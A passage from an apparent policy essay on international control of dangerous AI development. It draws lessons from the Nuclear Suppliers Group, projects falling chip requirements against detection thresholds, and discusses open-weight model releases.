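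The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better test of that. Its members decide by consensus which nuclear goods not to export, and Moscow has belonged since the 1970s and China since 2004. The group kept working through the last 15 years of the Cold War. But each great power bent the rules for a partner. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, and China later built more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an earlier contract covered them. Rivals can apparently keep a common export list for decades if each tolerates the other's exceptions. That might be good enough for limiting reactor exports, but under a similar agreement on AI, one of the exceptions could be a dangerous project.

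### What matters most to a forecast

The number of chips a dangerous project needs probably matters more than any other difference, because it determines whether the concentration of chipmaking is a lasting advantage. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today, and that this number falls by two-thirds each year, the rate in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. The last column uses the AI proposals' rough detection thresholds of 10,000 and 100 H100s.

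| Years from now | H100s needed | Could other countries find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Probably, from outside |
| 2 | 11,000 | Perhaps, from outside |
| 3 | 3,700 | Mostly through sales and power records |
| 6 | 140 | With difficulty |
| 7 | 46 | Probably not |

On these assumptions, the powers would have about two years when a project was easy to see, and perhaps four more when local officials could still find it. The Council took 17 months to ban North Korean coal, which would be fast enough, but nearly ten years to require full cargo inspections, which would be too slow. A ban on research that makes training cheaper could give the powers more time, but research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

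Open-weight releases matter almost as much, because they could let an outsider skip the training. How the two governments treat these releases is also the best available test of whether they fear outside projects enough to accept losses to stop them. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales but help the United States stay ahead of China, so they do not show that Washington would accept a loss for the sake of safety. A joint limit on publishing the most capable models would immediately take business and influence away from companies in both countries, and neither government has adopted one.
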